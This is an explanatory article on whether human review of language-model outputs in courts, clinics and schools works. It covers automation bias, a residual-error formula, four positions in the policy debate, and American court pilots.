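# Language models in courts, hospitals and schools, and whether human oversight of them works

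## What human oversight of a language model means

Human oversight of a language model means having people watch what the model produces and step in when it is wrong. It is now an everyday concern because judges, clinicians and teachers use language models to draft rulings, replies to patients, clinical notes, grades and comments on essays. The institutions that allow this usually assure people that someone checks each output before it is used. An output is whatever the model produces in a given case, such as a draft, a summary or a score.

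*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Its aim is to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. Under this definition, having a professional nearby is not enough, because somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them time to do it.

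### Why a language model's errors are hard to see

A language model is a system that produces text in reply to a request. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first train the model on an immense body of text, typically to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. They then train it further by rewarding the kinds of answer that people want. The aim in training only partly matches the aim in use, so a model can be very good at predicting words and still not be reliably accurate.

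A language model generates false statements by the same process as true ones, and in the same even prose. Fabricated content presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. A hallucinated court case will have two parties, a court, a year and a properly formatted citation, because citations in the model's training text look like that. The model will also give reasons when asked, and often unprompted, so a wrong answer can come with an orderly argument. The argument makes the answer more convincing, but it is not independent evidence, since the same model produced both.

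Bengio and colleagues list invented precedents in legal briefs among the documented failures, and note that users tend to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically. They also report that hallucinations have generally become less common. This is an improvement, but it makes review harder in one respect, because the reviewer has to stay alert for something that rarely happens.

### From request to effect

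Suppose a patient writes to her clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The clinic's software sends her message to a language model with an extract from her medical record. The extract leaves out a recent blood test showing that her kidneys are working poorly, and ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys. The model drafts a friendly reply saying that she can take it for up to five days, with food. The draft goes into a queue for review by a nurse, who compares it with the record and then edits, discards or approves it. The software sends the reply once the nurse approves it.

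A model's output takes effect when it changes something for the person concerned. A message to a patient takes effect when the patient receives it, a court order when the court enters it, and a grade when the school records it. A single click can both approve an output and put it into effect, but the two steps can also be days apart. For example, a teacher who approves marks on Monday for release on Friday could still withdraw them on Thursday.

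The draft's advice is sound for most adults, and only the blood test shows that it is wrong for this patient. What happens next depends on which of five arrangements the clinic actually uses, regardless of what is written in its policy.

| Arrangement | What happens to the ibuprofen reply | What the clinic's log contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reviews | The software sends it at once | A message with no approver |
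| The rules require a reviewer, but the output bypasses her | A forgotten setting sends any draft left unopened for a day | A message, sometimes under the nurse's name |
| Review is nominal | The nurse skims it and presses "approve" | An approval |
| Review is real, but the draft has anchored the reviewer | The nurse finds the blood test, reads it as borderline, and cuts five days to three | An approval with an edit |
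| Review comes only after effect | A pharmacist finds the reply in a monthly sample of sent messages | A message, then perhaps a correction |

Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or draft on a person's later judgment. The nurse started from the answer "yes, for five days" and adjusted the number of days. She might have ruled the drug out if she had started with the blood test and no draft answer.

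An auditor cannot tell from the last column whether an approval was nominal or followed a careful review that found nothing to change, because both leave the same entry. The anchored review leaves the most reassuring entry because it includes a correction, yet the patient still takes the drug. Bypassed review is easier to find, because an administrator can compare when each message went out with when anyone opened it. The pharmacist's sample comes too late for this patient, but it may lead the clinic to repair the extract, which would protect every patient after her.

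### In, on and over the loop

Most descriptions of human oversight refer to a loop. A human in the loop must approve each output. A human on the loop monitors a process that runs by itself and steps in when needed. A human over the loop checks overall performance, for example through error rates and samples. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "in the loop" to aviation, where the person's job was to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where it was to authorise the action; and to machine learning, where people's corrections became data for further training. A clinic that puts a nurse "in the loop" may hope that one click of approval will serve all three purposes.

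Definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" vary. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows European Union definitions from 2019, reserves "on the loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems and adds a "human in command", who holds ultimate authority over the system. Under this scheme, having a human in the loop is the stronger safeguard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a causal taxonomy by Baum and Laux, instead defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it would reach a decision without her but she can prevent, modify or override it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this distinction and concludes that when a human must approve every output, an approval given as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

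Most people would not go that far, and for the ibuprofen reply the same nurse can fill both roles, since the nurse has to click and is also free to rewrite. But the nurse can click without checking the reply, and a rule that requires a human in the loop guarantees only the click.

Baum and Laux argue that a reviewer who reads a draft closely and changes nothing has still overseen it, because she would have stopped a defective one. A low rate of edits therefore doesn't prove that review is nominal. Researchers can't tell from ordinary logs whether a reviewer would have stopped a defective draft, so they plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

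Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that approval of every output turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while a person over the loop learns late about harm to any one individual. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the metaphor "human in the loop". They say that writers use it to imply safety without saying what the human does, much as firms use "green" language to imply care for the environment. They do not measure how reviewers behave, but the five arrangements above partly support their argument about wording, because a hospital could truthfully describe at least three of them as having a "human in the loop".

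Gaube and colleagues classify oversight by what people act on, without using terms like "human in the loop". In real-time oversight, people correct single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they review many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system in response. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts. One person can have more than one role, as when a radiologist corrects a report and also tells the developers that the same error keeps occurring.

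### What a reviewer needs

To stop the ibuprofen reply, the nurse needs the authority to refuse it, enough time to check it, access to the blood test and not just the extract the model received, and enough clinical knowledge to understand the result. If she lacks any one of these, the others do little good. A competent nurse with only a minute per message may never open the laboratory results.

Gaube and colleagues set out the same conditions in more detail. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she is able to act and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances. They count willingness as part of ability, and organisations can reduce that willingness with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Adding people does not always help.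 When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they identified a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two.

Their strongest warning is about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They call the result an illusion of human control. The nurse looks like the person who made the mistake because her name is on the message. Whether the law would treat her that way, and what it means by oversight, are separate questions.

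### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time, access and authority may rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as the nurse does when approving the ibuprofen. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. This would have happened if the patient had also mentioned chest pain and the nurse had missed it because the draft left it out.

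The classic demonstration is a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka and her colleagues published in 1999, and which she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, in which they used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

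Out of 100 events, the monitor gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an alert, compared with 0.18 for students without the monitor. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

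They relied on the monitor even though, on average, they thought it was only about 82% reliable, when it was really 94%. People can say they distrust a system and still rely on it instead of looking for themselves. A warning that the model "can make mistakes" may therefore change what reviewers believe without changing what they check.

Skitka also found that the students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The monitor helped a good deal on the 88 events where it was right. An automated aid can therefore prevent more errors than automation bias causes.

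In a later review (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt searched the literature for *Automation bias* (2011), focusing on health care, and kept 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. They found that workload, task complexity and time pressure, which are common on hospital wards and in busy courts, all influenced the bias, as did the user's trust in the system.

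All of this work concerned older automation, such as alarms, flight aids and narrow decision-support software. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and described research on modern AI at work as still limited. The problem may be worse with language models because their errors can be harder to check. Skitka's students could see a correct gauge, whereas a judge who doubts a citation has to find the case. Fluent, assured prose may also invite more trust than an alarm does, though *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. However, judges and doctors may be more careful than the students, who were earning course credit and had a joystick to attend to. They have a professional reputation at stake and need not be doing anything else at the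 time.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a reviewer does catch some errors. Whether her work leaves fewer errors overall depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she spoils, for instance by "correcting" a dose that was already correct. The share of outputs still wrong after review is the residual error:

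residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Without her the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if she corrects more errors than she adds, which means *e* × *d* must be larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 outputs. In both columns the same reviewer corrects 60% of errors and makes 1% of correct outputs wrong.

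| | Model wrong 5% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 29.5 | 13.9 |

Review cuts the weaker model's errors from 50 to about 30, but raises the better model's from 10 to about 14. The reviewer is just as accurate in both cases, but the better model leaves her fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct outputs to spoil (990 instead of 950). Review breaks even when the model's error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 1.6% for this reviewer. Below that rate, the clinic would have fewer errors without her review.

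The formula's main weakness is that it treats every error alike. If the outputs the reviewer spoils are mostly clumsy rewordings, and the ones she corrects would have put someone in hospital, she is worth having even at an error rate well below 1%. The formula also assumes that each output is either right or wrong, which suits a drug dose better than the grade on a history essay. When review is bypassed or purely nominal, *d* and *f* are both zero, so the residual error is *e*. Review after an output has taken effect cannot stop that output from reaching people, although it can lower *e* for later ones.

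The reviewer's *d* depends partly on how long she looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from search theory: if an error takes κ minutes to find on average, then *V* minutes of checking will find it with probability 1 − exp(−*V*/κ). If κ is five minutes, Lijo's illustrative figure, one minute of checking finds about 18% of errors, five minutes 63% and ten minutes 86%. Lijo's expression for the errors that escape matches the first term of the residual error, but it has no second term because Lijo assumes that repaired drafts are sound and does not count correct outputs that the reviewer spoils.

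The share of errors she catches may also fall as the model improves. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, note that more accurate automation increases automation bias, which makes rare failures harder to catch. Lijo reaches a similar result without assuming any bias. The reviewer in Lijo's example knows the model's true error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. A missed error means ten hours lost, while an error she finds takes ten minutes to repair. As the model improves, she should check less, and the two effects cancel, so about 0.85% of outputs go out wrong whether the model errs 5% of the time or 1%. In the notation above, *d* drops from about 83% to about 15%. Below an error rate of 0.85%, she should not check at all. Lijo has tested this mathematical model's predictions only on AI reviewers,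 but it gives a reason to doubt the table's right-hand column, where the reviewer still catches 60% of errors from a model that makes very few.

A reviewer who believes the model errs a tenth as often as it does will let through up to ten times as many errors, and will appear to work faster. She can easily be wrong about the error rate, *e*, because an institution has to measure it on its own kind of task. By Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that *e* is below 0.85% requires auditing 352 drafts in a row without finding an error, and the auditors must be able to notice errors.

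## Four views on whether human review is enough

Most people who argue about human review would agree that a nurse with enough time, the full record and the power to refuse would probably have stopped the ibuprofen reply. They disagree about how often clinics, courts and schools will give reviewers all three, and about what to do if they don't.

Most of the debate falls into four positions. Some hold that the right safeguard is a responsible professional who reads and signs the output. Others think that review mostly fails and makes bad systems look safe. A smaller group would phase out review of individual outputs wherever the model does better than the reviewer. And some believe that review can work if institutions redesign the reviewer's job to support it. Much of this writing is about risk scores, autopilots and self-driving cars, so it applies to a language model's drafts only by analogy.

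### A professional who signs is the right safeguard

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas for more than twenty years, uses an AI tool to make a timeline of a case from court filings before a hearing. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has the tool draft his ruling, but only after he has decided the case. "I'm not strictly relying on an AI tool," he said in an interview with Wu for *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026). Two state judges, Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida, told Wu that they also decide first, then have the tool draft, and then edit.

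The order matters to their argument because a judge who has already reached a conclusion can compare the draft with it. The nurse had no answer of her own when she read the ibuprofen reply.

Holders of this view also point out that judges have long signed opinions drafted by their clerks, and senior doctors have long signed notes written by junior doctors. The Los Angeles County court is testing a drafting tool called Learned Hand with about six civil judges. Its spokesman, Rob Oftring, made the same comparison, saying that research attorneys and clerks have long helped with drafting and that "this assistance does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making". According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), judges in the pilot must review and edit every draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

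Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company behind Learned Hand, agrees. He calls the product a "judicial sous chef" and says that no technology company should be making consequential decisions for the public. The software compares each sentence of a generated order with the sources it cites, so a judge can check the order without trusting the company. Scott Schlegel, an appellate judge in Louisiana who helped write guidelines for an American Bar Association working group, told the ABA Journal that judges should treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything.

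Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, argues that a judge may use AI for research, summaries, editing and possibly drafting, as long as the judge verifies the output and makes the decision. This is roughly the standard that South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal applied to a human assistant. Milo recalls writing the first draft of an arbitration award there in 1999, when he was a trainee. The arbitrator had told Milo his view of the dispute and how to frame the award, and afterwards restructured and edited the draft. The losing company learned of Milo's role from the arbitrator's fee note and asked the courts to review the award. The Supreme Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrator. It found that the parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, and that what mattered was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

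The signer also knows the case. A judge has heard the parties, a doctor has examined the patient, and a teacher remembers what the pupil could do in September. The signer has something to lose too, because a person, unlike a language model, can be referred to a disciplinary body. In July 2026 Ingrid Opperman, a South African judge, listed eleven discrepancies in an acting judge's ruling, including a citation to a case that does not exist. She did not find that the acting judge had used AI, though she thought it the most plausible explanation for the invented case. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

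Opperman also gave a constitutional reason. South Africans have a right to have a court decide their disputes in a fair public hearing, and in her view a ruling whose true author was a machine would breach that right. Schlegel says similarly that "you want a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case". Neither reason depends on humans being more accurate than machines.

The most practical argument is that court filings keep increasing and many judges have no team of clerks. For them, the alternative to checking a draft may be writing every order from scratch at the end of a long day. Patterson finds that starting from a draft always saves time, but he still tells his staff not to let the tool's judgment replace their own.

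### Review mostly fails and makes bad systems look safe

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, has made the fullest case against relying on review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions, stress that officials must keep their discretion. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight. Green objects that all of these rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. His evidence comes from risk scores and similar tools, not language models.

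Green thinks the evidence shows that people can't oversee algorithms effectively. They follow incorrect advice and override correct advice, and their overrides may be biased. The arrangement is also circular, because an agency usually adopts an algorithm expecting it to make better decisions than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green doubts that better design can solve this, because measures such as training and confidence scores have helped only inconsistently. Workload adds to the difficulty. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

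Green argues that if review fails, a rule requiring it does harm, because the rule gives people a false sense of security about faulty or controversial tools. Instead of defending a dubious tool, an agency can point to the official who checks it. The vendor can say that its product only gives advice. When something goes wrong, both can blame the official.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to adopt the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. A clinic following the same rule would have to test its nurses with planted errors, at their real workload, before sending any patient a message. If the nurses caught too few, a policy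 requiring them to review every message would not be enough.

Green's scheme still allows mostly algorithmic decisions where the tool is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion. He objects to using human review to justify a tool that the agency could not defend without it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, asks who takes the blame when an automated system under human oversight fails. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases come from power stations, aircraft and cars.

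In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to judge it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers mostly attributed the accident to human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

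Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, is closer to a reviewer's situation. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilots then fail to recover the aircraft because automation has left them out of practice, the autopilot has still met its standard, and by that standard only the pilots can have malfunctioned. A clinic adopts much the same rule if it treats its drafting software as safe because a nurse can reject each message.

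Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She is also writing about public blame, which may differ from legal liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) considers legal responsibility as well. It classifies the ways human oversight arrangements fail, finds that many failures are outside the person's control, and warns lawmakers against making scapegoats of reviewers.

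Regulators keep creating such arrangements because of a mistake that Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A regulator sees that machines are fast and consistent and that people understand context, adds a person to the machine, and expects both sets of strengths. The result can just as easily have both sets of weaknesses, plus new ones where the machine hands over to the person. The paper cites sixteen crashes in which Tesla's driving software gave up control less than a second before impact. A driver may well handle strange debris on the road better than software does, but can't do so in under a second.

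The law can reward companies for including a person who does very little. Crootof and colleagues note that American makers of software for doctors could avoid costly regulation by designing their products to keep a human in the loop. They deliberately define a human in the loop to include people who cannot do what the regulator wants, because the law often puts such people in that role.

They want regulators to state what the person is for, and they list nine possible roles. The person might correct errors, act as a backup when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it. The person might also serve as a token of human involvement, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the system. The nurse in the clinic could have several of these roles, and each requires something different. To take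 responsibility, she only needs to be named and have a button to approve the replies. To correct errors, she needs to see the blood test. If she is there so that patients feel listened to, perhaps she should write the replies herself.

Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's diagnosis, but they propose regulating the person and the machine as one system, as governments already do with railways and nuclear reactors. This puts them close to those who would redesign the reviewer's job. They don't argue for or against handing decisions to machines.

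### Review should give way where the model does better

If a clinic's reviewer introduces more errors than she fixes, the clinic would make fewer mistakes without her. Few people have argued in print for removing such reviewers from courts or hospitals, and critics sometimes exaggerate what those few propose.

In law, Orly Lobel, a law professor, holds this view most clearly. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that the current impulse is to require a human in the loop by law, despite significant evidence that AI-based automation works in high-stakes fields, including health care, transport, finance and public administration. In her subtitle, she proposes to design "humans-out-of-the-loop law" rationally. Green wants agencies to prove that their reviewers are effective, whereas Lobel challenges people who insist on having a reviewer.

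In medicine, the person who comes closest to holding this view is Nicholson Price, who wrote *Humans in the Loop* with two co-authors. A footnote in that article summarizes his earlier work as arguing that medical AI will do tremendous good, that physicians will make lots of mistakes, and that they often won't make the AI better. In the same footnote Crootof, a co-author who disagrees with him, jokingly calls this "Pollyannaish" and "techno-utopian". Price's doubt about physicians is a premise of the case for withdrawing human review, but it is not itself a proposal to withdraw it, and the article makes no such proposal.

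Andrew Keane Woods, another law professor, argues in his article *Robophobia* that people are prejudiced against machines as decision-makers. EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022), a commentary on the article, expresses unease at "talk of making it a default to exclude humans entirely". The commentator has long promoted having people and AI search legal documents together. The quoted phrase is his, not Woods's. In the same passage, he puzzles over what Woods means by keeping *biased* decision-makers out of the loop, which is a narrower idea than excluding all humans.

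Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with a technology that is known to hallucinate. He therefore doesn't seem to hold this view, even though he and Shivam Saran have run experiments that compare language models with judges.

The argument is stronger than this short list of supporters suggests. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a competent reviewer can do more harm than good once the model is accurate enough. Approving sound drafts also takes her away from patients who need a nurse.

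Withdrawing review in stages also means that nobody has to trust the model without evidence. A clinic could start by reviewing every draft and counting the errors. If there were few enough, it could review messages after sending them, then check only a sample, and return to full review if the error rate rose. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing loosen supervision in similar stages. The clinic could also decide task by task, and stop reviewing appointment reminders long before it stops reviewing advice about drugs.

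To compare the model alone with the model plus a nurse fairly, a clinic would need to test both on cases with known answers. If it treats the nurse's edits as the right answers, it will never discover the nurse's mistakes.

### Review can work if the job is rebuilt around it

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of Green's criticism but think it is too early to give up on review. They consider the evidence mixed, since people have caught machines' errors in some studies. They argue that we need to know what a reviewer must have to be effective before we can say whether oversight works, and they propose four requirements.

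A reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the outcome. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or everyone ignores her objections. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She also needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which she can lose through lack of sleep or a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she must want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due. A nurse who mainly wants to clear her inbox by five o'clock may not meet this last condition, even if she meets the other three.

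Sterz and colleagues count a reviewer as effective only if she meets all four conditions, though how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes someone morally responsible. So they can put their definition in one line:

Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions

Under this formula, signing the ibuprofen reply did not make the nurse morally responsible for it if she could not have known about the blood test. The clinic makes her responsible by giving her the means to stop the reply. The formula also defines Elish's "moral crumple zone" more exactly, as someone who takes the blame while lacking power, knowledge or self-control. Sterz and colleagues say that legal responsibility may work differently.

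They also list sixteen things that help or hinder a reviewer, some in the software, some in the person and some in the workplace. One is whether the reviewer thinks about the case before seeing the machine's answer. Rodriguez already does this by deciding first and having the tool draft afterwards. Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, worries about judges who don't. In his experience, according to KFI AM 640, even a human clerk's tentative view greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. If he is right, comparing the model with a clerk does not remove the worry about anchoring, because clerks anchor judges too.

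Several of the other factors concern how managers set up the job. Reviewers who have practised on deliberately wrong outputs may get better at spotting real errors. A hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the strongest-looking candidates has conflicting roles. Reviewers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report each time they override the machine, they may accept a wrong output.

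Sterz and colleagues also describe a way to send people only the cases where they are needed. For some classification tasks, software can produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, limiting the person's choice to this set makes the person and the machine more accurate together. The method works better for choosing between labels than for handling a page of prose, but it shows that rebuilding review can mean removing it from the easy cases, much as Lobel might want.

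Their analysis also exposes a gap in Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists what an overseer must be able to do. The list includes interpreting the system's output but does not mention its input. A nurse could have understood every word of the ibuprofen draft and still missed the mistake, because it was in the input extract.

The reviewer's good intentions are the hardest of the four conditions to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into what makes work satisfying, says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad motives from reviewing badly. But designers can give the reviewer three things that most approval queues lack: a role that feels meaningful, a task that holds her attention and some freedom in how she does it.

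Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. The lowest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, where the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A hospital that tells patients "a clinician checks every message" is promising error detection, but catching errors may not justify the clinician's time if she also makes good drafts worse.

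Gaube and colleagues acknowledge limits to their approach. Explanations of how a system reached its output do not guarantee that a reviewer understands it. When many AI systems act together, reviewers may be unable to check them in real time, and developers may have to build in restrictions beforehand. Relying on AI can also erode the expertise that review requires. For example, a nurse who has spent five years approving AI drafts has had less practice answering patients herself. Gaube and colleagues want institutions to pay for training that maintains such skills. A clinic that bought the software to save nurses' time would have to use some of that time for training.

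### Where the four views part

An institution can mix these approaches, for instance by having a strict reviewer check drug advice and checking only a sample of everything else. People who hold these views still disagree about matters of fact and one matter of principle. The table lists five questions and the answer each view depends on.

| Question | A professional's signature is enough | Review mostly fails | Withdraw review in stages | Rebuild the job |
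| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do outputs take effect before anyone has reviewed them? | Rarely | Either; "often" helps its case | Either, if the errors do little harm or are easy to undo | Perhaps, but institutions can prevent it |
| Do reviewers catch the errors put in front of them? | Yes, under ordinary working conditions | No, they miss too many | Either; "no" helps its case | Not reliably today, but they could |
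| Is the result better with a reviewer than from the model alone? | Yes, unless a human decision is owed anyway | Not by enough to excuse a flawed tool | No, for the tasks that lose their reviewer | Yes, once the job has changed |
| Can training, interfaces and workflows make review better? | It would help, but the view does not depend on it | Not reliably enough | Not enough to beat the model alone | Yes, at a price that institutions will pay |
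| Is a human decision owed in any case? | "Yes" would rescue the view if reviewers add no accuracy | Either; if "yes", a nominal reviewer does not satisfy it | No, at least for the tasks in question | Either |

If a model did better without a reviewer, accuracy could no longer justify requiring a professional's signature. Schlegel and Opperman would still have their reasons for wanting a human judge, but those reasons are much less plausible for an appointment reminder. Even a firm commitment to human judgment in principle would therefore leave a good deal of work open to automation.

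Green's view would weaken if ordinary reviewers with ordinary workloads caught most errors. One success in a laboratory would not be enough, because he asks each agency for evidence about the oversight it proposes. The case for redesigning the reviewer's job is the hardest to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on bad design. For a fair test, an experimenter would have to specify the new design and the workload in advance, then count the errors that remain.

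## Courts: how judges use language models and when rulings issue unchecked

It is easier in courts than in most workplaces to find out whether a language model's output took effect before anyone reviewed it. The docket, the official record of a case, is often public, and the losing side has a reason to read the ruling closely. If a court issues an unchecked draft, there is a fair chance that somebody will notice and the court will have to explain itself.

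Courts differ a lot in how far they have adopted language models. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe the American approach as cautious and fragmented, partly because of early experiences with risk scores and partly because no central body runs the courts. Judges in Shenzhen, in southern China, use a single system for nearly all their civil cases.

### What American federal judges report

The best figures on American judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who has a tool draft some of his rulings. In December 2025 the researchers emailed 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 active federal judges they had identified, and 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

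Judges mostly use AI for tasks other than writing rulings. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about purposes, two said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, three to edit such documents, and two to make decisions.

The margin of error, about nine percentage points, accounts only for chance in which judges were sampled, not for the 390 who never answered. If none of them had used a tool, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or users may have preferred to keep quiet. The answers are also slightly unreliable, since fifteen judges reported using a listed tool and then, two questions later, said they did not use AI in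 their work. Only six appeals judges replied, and the researchers did not survey state judges, who make up most of the country's judges.

A bigger weakness for finding unchecked rulings is that judges had to answer on behalf of their staff. About 45% said nobody else in their chambers used AI, and several said they didn't know. One described a clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. A fifth of the judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, and about a quarter have no official policy. A judge who has banned AI will probably report that nobody uses it, even if some staff do.

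The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate in October 2025 that it had sent interim guidance on AI to all federal courts that July. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool generates, and warns against delegating the decision itself to the tool. But the office said it does not systematically track nationally how often judges have had to act on filings suspected of containing AI errors. Nobody can therefore calculate a failure rate for federal courts, and researchers can study only the failures that became public.

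### The California pilots

Six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys are testing Learned Hand, an AI tool they use to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, which republished an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. The court's contract is worth roughly $314,000. In neighbouring Riverside County, which has a $10,000 agreement, seven civil and probate attorneys have access and mainly use the tool for research memos. The head of that court says they do not use it for tentative rulings.

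The two courts review the model's work differently. In Riverside, an attorney reads it before the judge sees a memo, so two people have a chance to catch an error, although the judge may trust the memo as a colleague's work. In Los Angeles, the judge may be editing the model's draft directly. But California judges often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing so that the lawyers can argue against it. Each side can then look for mistakes before the ruling takes effect, and has much more reason to do so than the judge.

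The tool checks each sentence against its source, which should catch an invented case or a misquotation. The check is unlikely to catch a relevant case that the draft leaves out, or a false statement that the draft repeats accurately from a party's filing. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results.

It is unclear how much of this is happening in live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing uses motions judges have already decided, and that the court is months or even years from putting such a tool into service. But the contract permits tests on live cases. If all the testing is on decided motions, it puts no litigant at risk, but the court also learns little about how carefully a busy judge will check a draft when the answer isn't already known.

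Litigants may not find out that a model drafted a ruling in their case. Both courts require disclosure only when a document is written entirely with generative AI, so a draft that a judge has edited probably falls outside the rule. Neither court would say whether the parties know about the tests on their cases. Disclosure matters because it would alert lawyers to look up every citation in a tentative ruling that a model drafted.

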